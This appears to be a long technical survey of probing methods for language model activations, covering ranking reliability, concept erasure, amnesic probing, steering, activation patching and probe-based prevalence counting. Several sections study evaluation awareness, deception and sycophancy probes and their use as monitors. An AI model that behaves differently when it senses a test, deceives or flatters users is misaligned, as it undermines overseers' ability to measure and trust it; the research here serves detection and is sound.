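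A facet such as framing can shift every model's score equally, or it can affect some models more than others. The second effect is an interaction between model and facet, and only interactions with the model can change a ranking. Suppose models A and B score 0.60 and 0.70 under one framing. If they score 0.70 and 0.80 under another, the second framing is easier but B is still ahead. If they score 0.80 and 0.70 instead, A moves ahead.

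Analysis of variance estimates how much of the variance comes from each source and interaction. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies the theory to models' expressed preferences, explains that an estimate below zero means the data cannot separate that source from noise. A second step predicts how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which measures how consistently models recommend brands, uses this step to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models.

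For a study with k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi the interaction of model and items, and σ²_res everything left over. A value of 1 means that new framings and items would give the same comparison between models, and 0 means that the scores say nothing lasting about them. A common minimum is 0.80.

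In Noël's data, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The ratios in the paper imply that, with σ²_m set to 1, σ²_mf is about 46, σ²_mi about 3.4 and σ²_res about 5.5. For one framing and one block of items the reliability is therefore

1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5.5) ≈ 0.018

The same components give the following values for other designs.

| Framings | Blocks of items | Reliability |
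|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.021 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 36, all independent | 4 | 0.32 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

More items leave the interaction with the framing untouched, so they barely improve a study with a single framing.

The row for 36 framings assumes that all 36 are independent, but Noël's came from only six evaluation and six deployment framings. If a model reacts unusually to one evaluation framing, the effect appears in six pairs at once. The term σ²_mf/k therefore has to become

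σ²_me/6 + σ²_md/6 + σ²_med/36

where e is the evaluation framing and d the deployment framing. The terms involving items change in the same way. With this correction, Noël reports a reliability of 0.257 for the full design. Treating the 36 pairs as unrelated when estimating the components gives 0.629, which is even higher than the limit for unlimited framings in the table. The estimated components evidently depend a great deal on how the analysis groups the framings.

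The number of framings needed is therefore uncertain too. Given the measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models, no number of framings would reach 0.80 unless the study also used more items. If the models differed as much as their published scores do, about nine framings would be enough, but those scores span 0.102, while the averages over all framings span only 0.023. Noël estimates 56 evaluation framings under the crossed analysis.

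#### How far the result carries

Four small models from one family provide very little data for estimating variance between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which ranked models on safety benchmarks, reported a reliability of 0.251 from five models, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the 0.018, but it would probably also be wide.

Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 and four OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The correlation with size was again positive in some cases and negative in others, but the other figures changed.

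| Models | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one framing | Framings with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 83% |

On OLMo-2, about 10 framings would reach a reliability of 0.80. One framing is too few in all three model families, but the exact percentages differ between them.

The framings are also one author's choice. The more varied the framings, the larger the interaction, and nobody knows how varied other researchers' framings would be. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out the published method, which differed in details that papers rarely report, such as the layers searched and the treatment of line breaks. In an analysis that included the choice among these 12 as another facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

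#### The two published claims

Noël re-analysed both earlier studies using their released data. One test was whether larger models scored higher in Chaudhary and colleagues' study only because the search over layers favoured them. Subtracting the score that such a search would reach by chance lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561, so the result held. Noël could not run the stricter test with shuffled labels on these models. Two of the released score files also seem to have rows and columns swapped, and whether a published relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is right.

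Even without that complication, a correlation of 0.60 from 15 models has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.85. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but they come from only four families, and models in a family share much of their design and training. The data are much stronger evidence for an upward trend in this collection of models than for a law for forecasting.

Manek's claim about depth held up less well. When Noël resampled the items, the position of the best layer typically varied over 26% of the model's depth, and by as much as 83%, because many layers had almost the same score. Noël concludes that the data are insufficient to tell whether the best depth shifts with model size. But a typical range of 26% is too small to explain the difference between a best layer at 97% depth and one at 2%, so the shift between the smaller and the largest Qwen models may still be real.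 Reporting how often each layer scores best across resamples would be more informative than naming a single layer.

Noël attributes the studies' disagreement about the effect of size to framing. The experiment shows that framing can reverse the sign of the effect, but it probably did not do so here, because both studies used a set of 203 contrasting prompts that goes back to earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues. The studies differ more obviously in the models they tested, and Noël also says that their slopes were never directly comparable.

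The scores may not measure awareness. The 400 scoring prompts contrast multiple-choice questions about AI with ordinary user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. For four Qwen models, directions fitted with shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which tested a single Llama model, also found that such probes may respond to a prompt's layout. Singh and Chaudhary argue in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) that this is mainly true of smaller models and that larger ones rely more on context. They compared six models from three families, so their claim about size needs the same test with several framings and more models.

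## Does the model use what the probe finds?

Researchers call a property "encoded but not used" if a probe can decode it but it never affects the output. Bau Lab's vowel count was only an illustration, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) produced real cases in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless.

### Properties the task does not need

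The networks were trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers selected the 69,652 pairs, out of 392,702 training pairs, in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense could not help to distinguish the three answers. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on equally many pairs from the full collection, then fitted probes for tense to the networks' sentence vectors. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The words that carried the label in the probes' training data did not appear in the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words.

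These are the probe accuracies for one of the networks, an older type that reads the sentence word by word in both directions. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe's scores barely depend on whether the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When networks trained on the full collection started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

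In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. When they made the network's vectors smaller, accuracy on the task stayed about the same while the probe's accuracy fell. Networks may therefore keep irrelevant information simply because they have room for it.

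### Removing a property

One way to intervene is to remove the property from the activations and see what happens to the output. The simplest way is to project out the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Afterwards w · h′ is zero for every activation, so this probe can no longer tell any two of them apart. A probe with a different direction may still succeed. Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the removal:

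1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until no probe does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.

The table applies this to four activations of two numbers each, along with two other methods.

| Label | Activation | After one projection | Difference of means removed | LEACE |
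|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Positive | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negative | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Negative | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The probe with the widest gap between the classes has the direction (1, −1). It scores both positives 1 and both negatives −1. Projecting out this direction moves all four activations onto the diagonal, where a new probe can still classify three of them correctly. A second round removes the diagonal too, so every activation becomes (0, 0). This also erases the second number in each activation, which takes the same values in both classes and can't predict the label by itself.

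The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Projecting out this direction makes the classes identical in one step and keeps the second number.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear removal is complete, meaning that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation, so for a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, replacing every example with its class average never raises the loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement turns all examples into the same point, where a probe can do no better than a constant guess.

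Many transformations make the averages equal. The method LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions in which the class averages still differ, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, if the covariance matrix has an inverse, this comes to

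h′ = h − [d · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

where d is the difference of means, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The formula uses one direction, Σ⁻¹d, to measure how much to remove, and another, d, to remove it. In the example it turns (x, y) into (y, y). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for removing the difference of means and 3 for two rounds of iterative projection.

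LEACE doesn't guarantee that a nonlinear probe will fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can be informative when judged by AUROC. Suppose the scores are 3, −1, −1 and −1 in one class and all 0 in the other. Both classes average zero, but if we pair each example in one class with each example in the other, the second class scores higher in three quarters of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A researcher who checks the removal by AUROC may find a signal that LEACE isn't designed to remove.

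### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from the final vector of each word and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Any large change to the vectors is likely to lower accuracy, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions.

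The table gives results in per cent. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the word itself was in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right, property removed | Words right, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
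| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing this information did not hurt the model's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use it in earlier layers. Removing the basic part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it by about 4. The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is less telling, because the removal took out 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random lowered accuracy by 82 points.

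They also concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for the task, based on a rank correlation of 0.085. But they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule out a strong correlation.

In a harder version, the researchers hid the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Removing basic part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing information at random left it at 55%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with words of another kind, such as "rotate" for "and" in one sentence. Such errors make sense if the model uses the part of speech to choose what kind of word to predict.

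#### The 2025 rerun

How much a property seems to matter depends heavily on how it is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. Each cell below gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after the property was removed and after random removal.

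| Property | Iterative projection | Class means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those properties. The other methods removed only 12 to 45 directions, and targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time, but the effects were smaller. Removing the basic part of speech with LEACE had an effect of 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in the original study.

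The random control is also easier to pass when a method removes few directions. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for 1.6% of the variation in the vectors on average, whereas directions between class averages may account for much more. A harder control would remove directions that account for just as much variation but are unrelated to the property.

No removal method avoids confounds. If the labels correlate with another property, the removal takes out part of that property too. For example, words with different parts of speech also differ in meaning and frequency, so removing part of speech also removes some information about meaning and frequency, which the model may have needed.

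### Adding a direction and swapping activations

Removal predicts only that the model will get worse, which can happen for many reasons. Steering makes a more specific prediction. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction d to the activations while the model processes a text:

h′ = h + αd

If the model uses the property and d represents it, a positive α should make the model's output more like its output for texts that have the property.

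Activation swapping, or activation patching, needs no direction at all. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activation for "France" at one layer. The model then processes "The capital of Italy is", and at the same layer the researcher replaces the activation for "Italy" with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the swapped activation carried information that later layers use to choose the answer. A common measure is the share of the original difference that the swap produces:

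(y_swapped − y_Italy) / (y_France − y_Italy)

Suppose y is the probability of "Paris". If y is 0.9 for the French sentence, 0.1 for the Italian one and 0.7 after the swap, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

A full swap transfers everything the activation contains, not only the property that interests the researcher. To test one direction, the researcher can swap only the component along it. With d scaled to length 1,

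h_B′ = h_B + [d · (h_A − h_B)] d

where h_A is the saved activation and h_B the one that the researcher changes.

### Why the best detector may steer badly

A classifier can gain accuracy from numbers that don't represent the property. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the class averages differed only in the first number, but the best linear probe had the direction (1, −0.8) because the second number helped cancel noise. Suppose later layers read the property from the first number alone. Adding a vector of length 1 along the difference of means raises that number by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.78 and lowers the second number by 0.62, which may change something unrelated, such as sentence length.

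The direction may also represent a copy of the information that no later layer uses. Or the probe may work best at a layer after the model has used the property, where a change is too late to affect the output.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* directly compared detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). The researchers scaled every direction so that α = 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. They then asked the model whether the behaviour was present in a steered transcript, and used the same formula as for swapping to measure the change in its yes-or-no answer.

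For high-stakes situations in real conversations, the order was exactly reversed.

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Effect on the answer at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.737 | 1.34 |

Detection worked best at layer 20, but the researchers steered at layers 6 to 10, where steering had the largest effect on the answer. They used the difference of means to select the layers in both cases, which somewhat favours that method.

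For deception, the difference of means again had the largest effect on the answer. For sycophancy, the difference of means was the best detector when it read the last token (AUROC 0.879), but the attention probe's direction steered best. The researchers never steered with the last-token direction, so they could not show that the best detector of sycophancy steered poorly.

Steering that changed the model's answer about a transcript also did not necessarily change its behaviour. In a separate test, another language model rated texts that Llama wrote while being steered on a scale from 1 to 10. For the real conversations, steering with the difference of means raised the rating for high stakes only from 1.67 to 2.38, despite its large effect on the yes-or-no answer. For sycophancy in mathematics, it raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42 at α = 1 but moved the yes-or-no answer the wrong way.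 The coherence rating at α = 1 was only 4.17, compared with 9.21 at α = 0.5. An average of 24 texts per setting leaves some room for chance, but the large rise in the sycophancy rating probably reflects a real change in the text, though not necessarily a change to ordinary sycophancy.

### Evaluation awareness that models seldom mention

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probe results with models' statements about being tested. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction's AUROC on new prompts from a benchmark and from ordinary chats exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models.

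The models then answered 1,000 benchmark prompts three times each. GPT-5.4 rated the answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. Depending on the model, 94% to 99.8% of answers received a 0. The correlation between the probe's score and this rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below that of a random direction.

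Steering activations towards the evaluation side nevertheless raised the average rating by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and at some strengths the model returned nothing.

The internal signal and the models' statements may still be related despite the low correlation. Almost all the ratings were zero, and all the prompts came from a benchmark, so neither measure covered its full range. The steering result is also ambiguous. Because one side of each pair mentions evaluation, the added direction may make words about testing more likely without changing how the model treats the task. The pairs also use only one framing, and scores of this kind are sensitive to framing.

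The strength of the added vector also matters. At the maximum strength, Heidari and colleagues added a vector whose length matched the typical length of a prompt's average activation. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees, which is a very large change.

### Hazards in medical messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an internal signal could be used to correct a model's mistakes. The test set was 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and doctors had judged that 144 of them described a hazard, such as an overdose. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

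The researchers tried four methods of correcting the answers. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
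| Qwen: 20 hazard features of a sparse autoencoder set to high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Even the best method left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. At strength 1, the layer-23 direction did no better than a random one. At strength 5, it gained a net 10 cases while the random direction lost a net 6, so it probably has a specific effect. The researchers did not complete the random control at strength 10. These counts include only hazards, so a direction that made the model raise the alarm more often, whether or not there was a hazard, would also look good.

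Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They calculated it by subtracting the model's detection rate, 45%, from the probe's AUROC, which is a different quantity. A fair comparison would set the probe's cut-off to give the same false-alarm rate as the model, about 16%, and count the hazards the probe finds. The 45% is also too low, because the researchers classified answers by keywords and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined keyword classifier raised the rate to 73%, so the model probably caught at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

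The AUROC of 0.982 may also be misleading. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that only distinguished real messages from those written for the study would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.954 at layer 3, which is consistent with wording contributing a lot to its score.

Furthermore, the directions that the researchers added pointed from missed hazards to detected ones and did not come from this probe. At layer 23, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one separating hazards from harmless cases. The study therefore shows that these corrections worked poorly, but not that the model had near-perfect knowledge it failed to use. The researchers also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a human. The probe would have to work on new messages,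 but the model would not have to use the signal.

### When an intervention has no effect

If an intervention on a property doesn't change a model's output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because other pathways may carry the same information. Suppose the model gives a warning if either of two features, a and b, is active, and a hazard activates both. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, although removing both stops the warning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed one.

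Later layers can also restore what a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the basic part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore proposes removing a property at every layer in turn. This gives the model fewer ways to recover the property but increases the risk of damaging the model more generally.

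Basu and colleagues found that changing sparse autoencoder features had no effect, which they attribute to compensation by later layers. The intervention may instead have been too weak, since changing random features had no effect either. A positive control would help to decide between these explanations. If the same method can change an output that is known to depend on other features at that layer, a weak intervention is a less likely reason for its failure on the hazard features.

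### When an intervention works

A successful intervention may make the model do something it never does by itself. Consider activations with two numbers, p and q. p is 1 for sentences about France and −1 for sentences about Italy, but no later layer uses it. q is always 0 in ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. A probe with the direction (1, 1) classifies perfectly because p + q equals p in ordinary text.

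Copying only the component along this direction from a French sentence, (1, 0), into an Italian one, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value that never normally occurs, so the output may change even though the model ignores p. Copying the whole vector would give (1, 0) and have no effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues for this kind of illusion, in which a swap within a few directions activates a pathway other than the one under study.

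A researcher can look for such cases by comparing the activations after the change with those from ordinary texts. It also helps to report the smallest strength that works and to check that the output remains coherent. An activation can have a normal score along the chosen direction and still be abnormal along another, as in this example.

### Evidence that would support a claim of use

It takes a combination of tests to rule out all of these explanations. Take the claim that a model uses whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". A probe should classify the subject correctly in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", where the nearest noun would give the wrong answer. Removing the probe's direction at the probed layer and the later ones should bring the choice of verb close to chance but leave other predictions mostly intact. Removing unrelated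 directions with the same amount of variation should affect the choice of verb much less.

Changing the activation along the direction should also produce the predicted error. If the researcher gives a plural subject the value typical of singular ones, the model should switch from "are" to "is" and keep the rest of the sentence's meaning. Swapping the full activation between matched sentences should have the same effect, and this check doesn't rely on the fitted direction. All these tests need sentences that weren't used to find the direction or choose the strength of the change.

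If swapping works but removal does nothing, the model may have a second pathway, or the swap may have activated one that is normally inactive. If removal does harm but neither steering nor swapping produces the predicted verb, the removal probably damaged something else. The Othello interventions are persuasive because, after them, the model predicted the complete set of legal moves on the edited board, which general damage would be very unlikely to produce.

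## What can probes measure across millions of texts and many models?

A probe used only for counting doesn't have to pass these causal tests. Its main attraction is that it needs very little computation and storage. For each token, a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers performs 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion. If the model is already processing the text, as a chatbot does, the probe adds about one multiplication for every two million the model performs. Saving one layer's activations for a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each takes about 8 terabytes at 16-bit precision, but saving only each token's score takes 2 gigabytes.

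At that price, researchers can ask statistical questions about a state such as deception or distress:

- How often does it occur?
- In which kinds of text does it occur?
- When does it become decodable during training?
- How does it differ between versions of a model?

The answers are rates and comparisons, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can get both badly wrong.

### Counting a rare event

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 conversations have a property (a prevalence of 0.1%), and a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

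| | Have the property | Lack it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The probe flags 1.089% of texts, which is 11 times the prevalence, and only 8% of those flags are correct. Yet its AUROC would be 0.995 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread.

If the error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the prevalence. With a detection rate r, a false-positive rate f and a prevalence θ, the flag rate is

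p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In this example, the estimate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it and calls it "adjusted count".

The result is extremely sensitive to f. The table shows what the formula gives when the researcher assumes r = 90% and f = 1% but the actual rates differ.

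| Actual detection rate | Actual false-positive rate | Flags | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 0.10% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 11,889 | 0.21% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9,891 | −0.01% |
| 80% | 1% | 10,790 | 0.09% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate doubles the prevalence estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten percentage points in the detection rate changes it by about a tenth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) derives the same asymmetry. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

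An ordinary test set is too small to estimate the false-positive rate f precisely enough. With 2,000 labelled conversations that lack the property, the 95% interval for a rate of 1% is about ±0.44 percentage points, more than four times the prevalence of 0.1%. Narrowing it to ±0.01 points would take about 3.8 million labels, more than there are conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar, using a false-positive rate from 94 labelled pairs, of which 3 were wrong. It resampled the error rates along with whole papers, so its intervals include the uncertainty in those rates. With 3 errors in 94, f could be between about 0.7% and 9%, a range that would make it impossible to estimate a prevalence of 0.1%.

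### How a labelled random sample helps

The test set may also differ from the conversations the researcher wants to count. Labelling a random sample of those conversations by hand solves this problem, but how much this improves the estimate depends on how the researcher draws the sample. The table gives the approximate 95% margin around the true count of 1,000 for three ways of using 10,000 labels.

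| Use of the labels | Margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the probe | ±620 |
| Random sample, used to correct the probe's flag rate | ±1,960 |
| 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged conversations | ±280 |

The second method adds the average of (label − flag) in the sample to the flag rate of the whole collection, with labels and flags written as 0 or 1. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes this method, which comes from Angelopoulos and colleagues, for counting newspaper articles about protests. The method needs no assumption about r or f and works well when the classifier makes few mistakes relative to the number of positives. Here the probe makes 10,090 mistakes and there are 1,000 positives, so correcting the flag rate gives a worse estimate than ignoring the probe.

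The third method uses the flags only to decide what to label. If 83 of the 1,000 flagged conversations and 1 of the 9,000 unflagged ones turn out to have the property, the estimate is

10,890 × 0.083 + 989,110 / 9,000 ≈ 904 + 110 = 1,014

If the false-positive rate were really 1.1%, there would be 11,889 flags, but only about 76 in 1,000 would be correct. The first term would be 11,889 × 0.076, again about 904, so the researcher doesn't need to know f. The margin of ±280 is rough because the unflagged sample contains about one positive on average, and each positive found there adds 110 to the estimate.

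Dobi and colleagues go further by using a classifier's scores, not just its flags. Their system at Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Every item has a known chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and its risk score, and an item with a 1 in 500 chance counts 500 times as much as one that is certain to be selected. A small minimum chance keeps low-scoring items in the sample. A language model labels the items, and people check a subsample drawn in the same way, so that the error rates apply to the content being measured. The system has run daily for over a year, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. They apply the correction formula once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also distrust sudden increases until someone has checked them, because errors in labelling rare events mostly push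 the estimate up.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows this upward bias in 2,977 British police incident logs. A language model flagged statements suggesting that a person was vulnerable in one of four ways. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimated prevalence of all four.

### In which kinds of text does a state occur?

Comparing kinds of text requires a separate error rate for each. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of conversations about programming and 2% of those about medicine, the property will seem twice as common in medicine even if it never occurs in either. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a similar error in language models' labels for online forum comments. The labels made hostility appear to escalate after comments that addressed someone as "you". Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the problem, and correcting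 for overall error rates didn't remove it, because the errors depended on a comment's position in the conversation. The labelled sample used to estimate error rates therefore has to cover every situation being compared.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares four kinds of conversation by projecting activations onto a single direction. The higher the projection, the more the activations resemble those of the model's usual character, a helpful assistant, rather than those of other characters. Three frontier models simulated the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For all three target models and all three simulated users, projections stayed high when the model helped with coding or writing but fell in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

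A regression on a numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted the next projection with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous projection with an R² of only 0.10. Much of what the direction measures may therefore follow from the message's topic and tone, which a reader could assess without access to the model. The researchers chose how many conversations of each kind to run, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such shifts happen in ordinary use.

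Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied directions for 171 emotion concepts to large text collections, including LMSYS Chat 1M, a set of a million conversations with chatbots. They made the directions from 1,200 short stories about each emotion, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations for emotionally neutral texts vary. The passages with the highest scores matched the intended emotions. This is a good check on high scores, but estimating how common each emotion is would require a cut-off and a labelled sample from the whole range of scores.

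Researchers can also score texts that the probed model did not write. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) built new emotion directions for Llama-3.1-8B, then scored the emotional content of messages between AI agents by running each message through that model. The scores reflect how Llama represents the messages, which may differ from what happened inside the model that wrote them. This method also requires running Llama on every message, which eliminates most of the savings in compute.

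### When does a property appear during training?

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and a researcher can fit a new probe to each one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, did this for 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) from the untrained model to step 36,000. The task was to distinguish the two sides of contrast pairs.

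| Contrast | Example | Decodable from step |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "She betrayed / greeted the woman" | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative opinion | "excellent / terrible food" | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lying to protect or to humiliate a brother | 5,000 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 6,000 |

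A probe can solve the moral task by recognising words such as "betrayed", so the order doesn't show that the model learned morality before grammar. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the timing depends on how easily a probe can get the answer from individual words. The evidence for moral meaning in context comes from a separate test, in which he fitted the probe on three kinds of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words.

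The accuracy of the probe for single moral words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards. Accuracy this close to its maximum can't show whether the representation is still developing, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and looked for the smallest amount that brought accuracy below 60%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of σ to each activation value adds noise with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖ to the score of a linear probe with weights w. The test therefore measures how far the examples lie from the probe's boundary, which can increase after accuracy has levelled off.

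However, doubling every activation also doubles the noise that the probe can tolerate, without adding any information. Activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, which accounted for most of the apparent difference in robustness between layers. Adjusting for activation size also removed most of the change in robustness after accuracy levelled off, so the evidence for continued development in this period is weaker than the unadjusted results suggest.

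### Can a probe move from one model version to the next?

Developers usually derive several models from one base model, which has learned only to predict text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (October 2026) tested whether a probe fitted on a base model still works on two models derived from it. One was a chat model from the base model's developer. The other was a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples produced with its larger reasoning model, R1.

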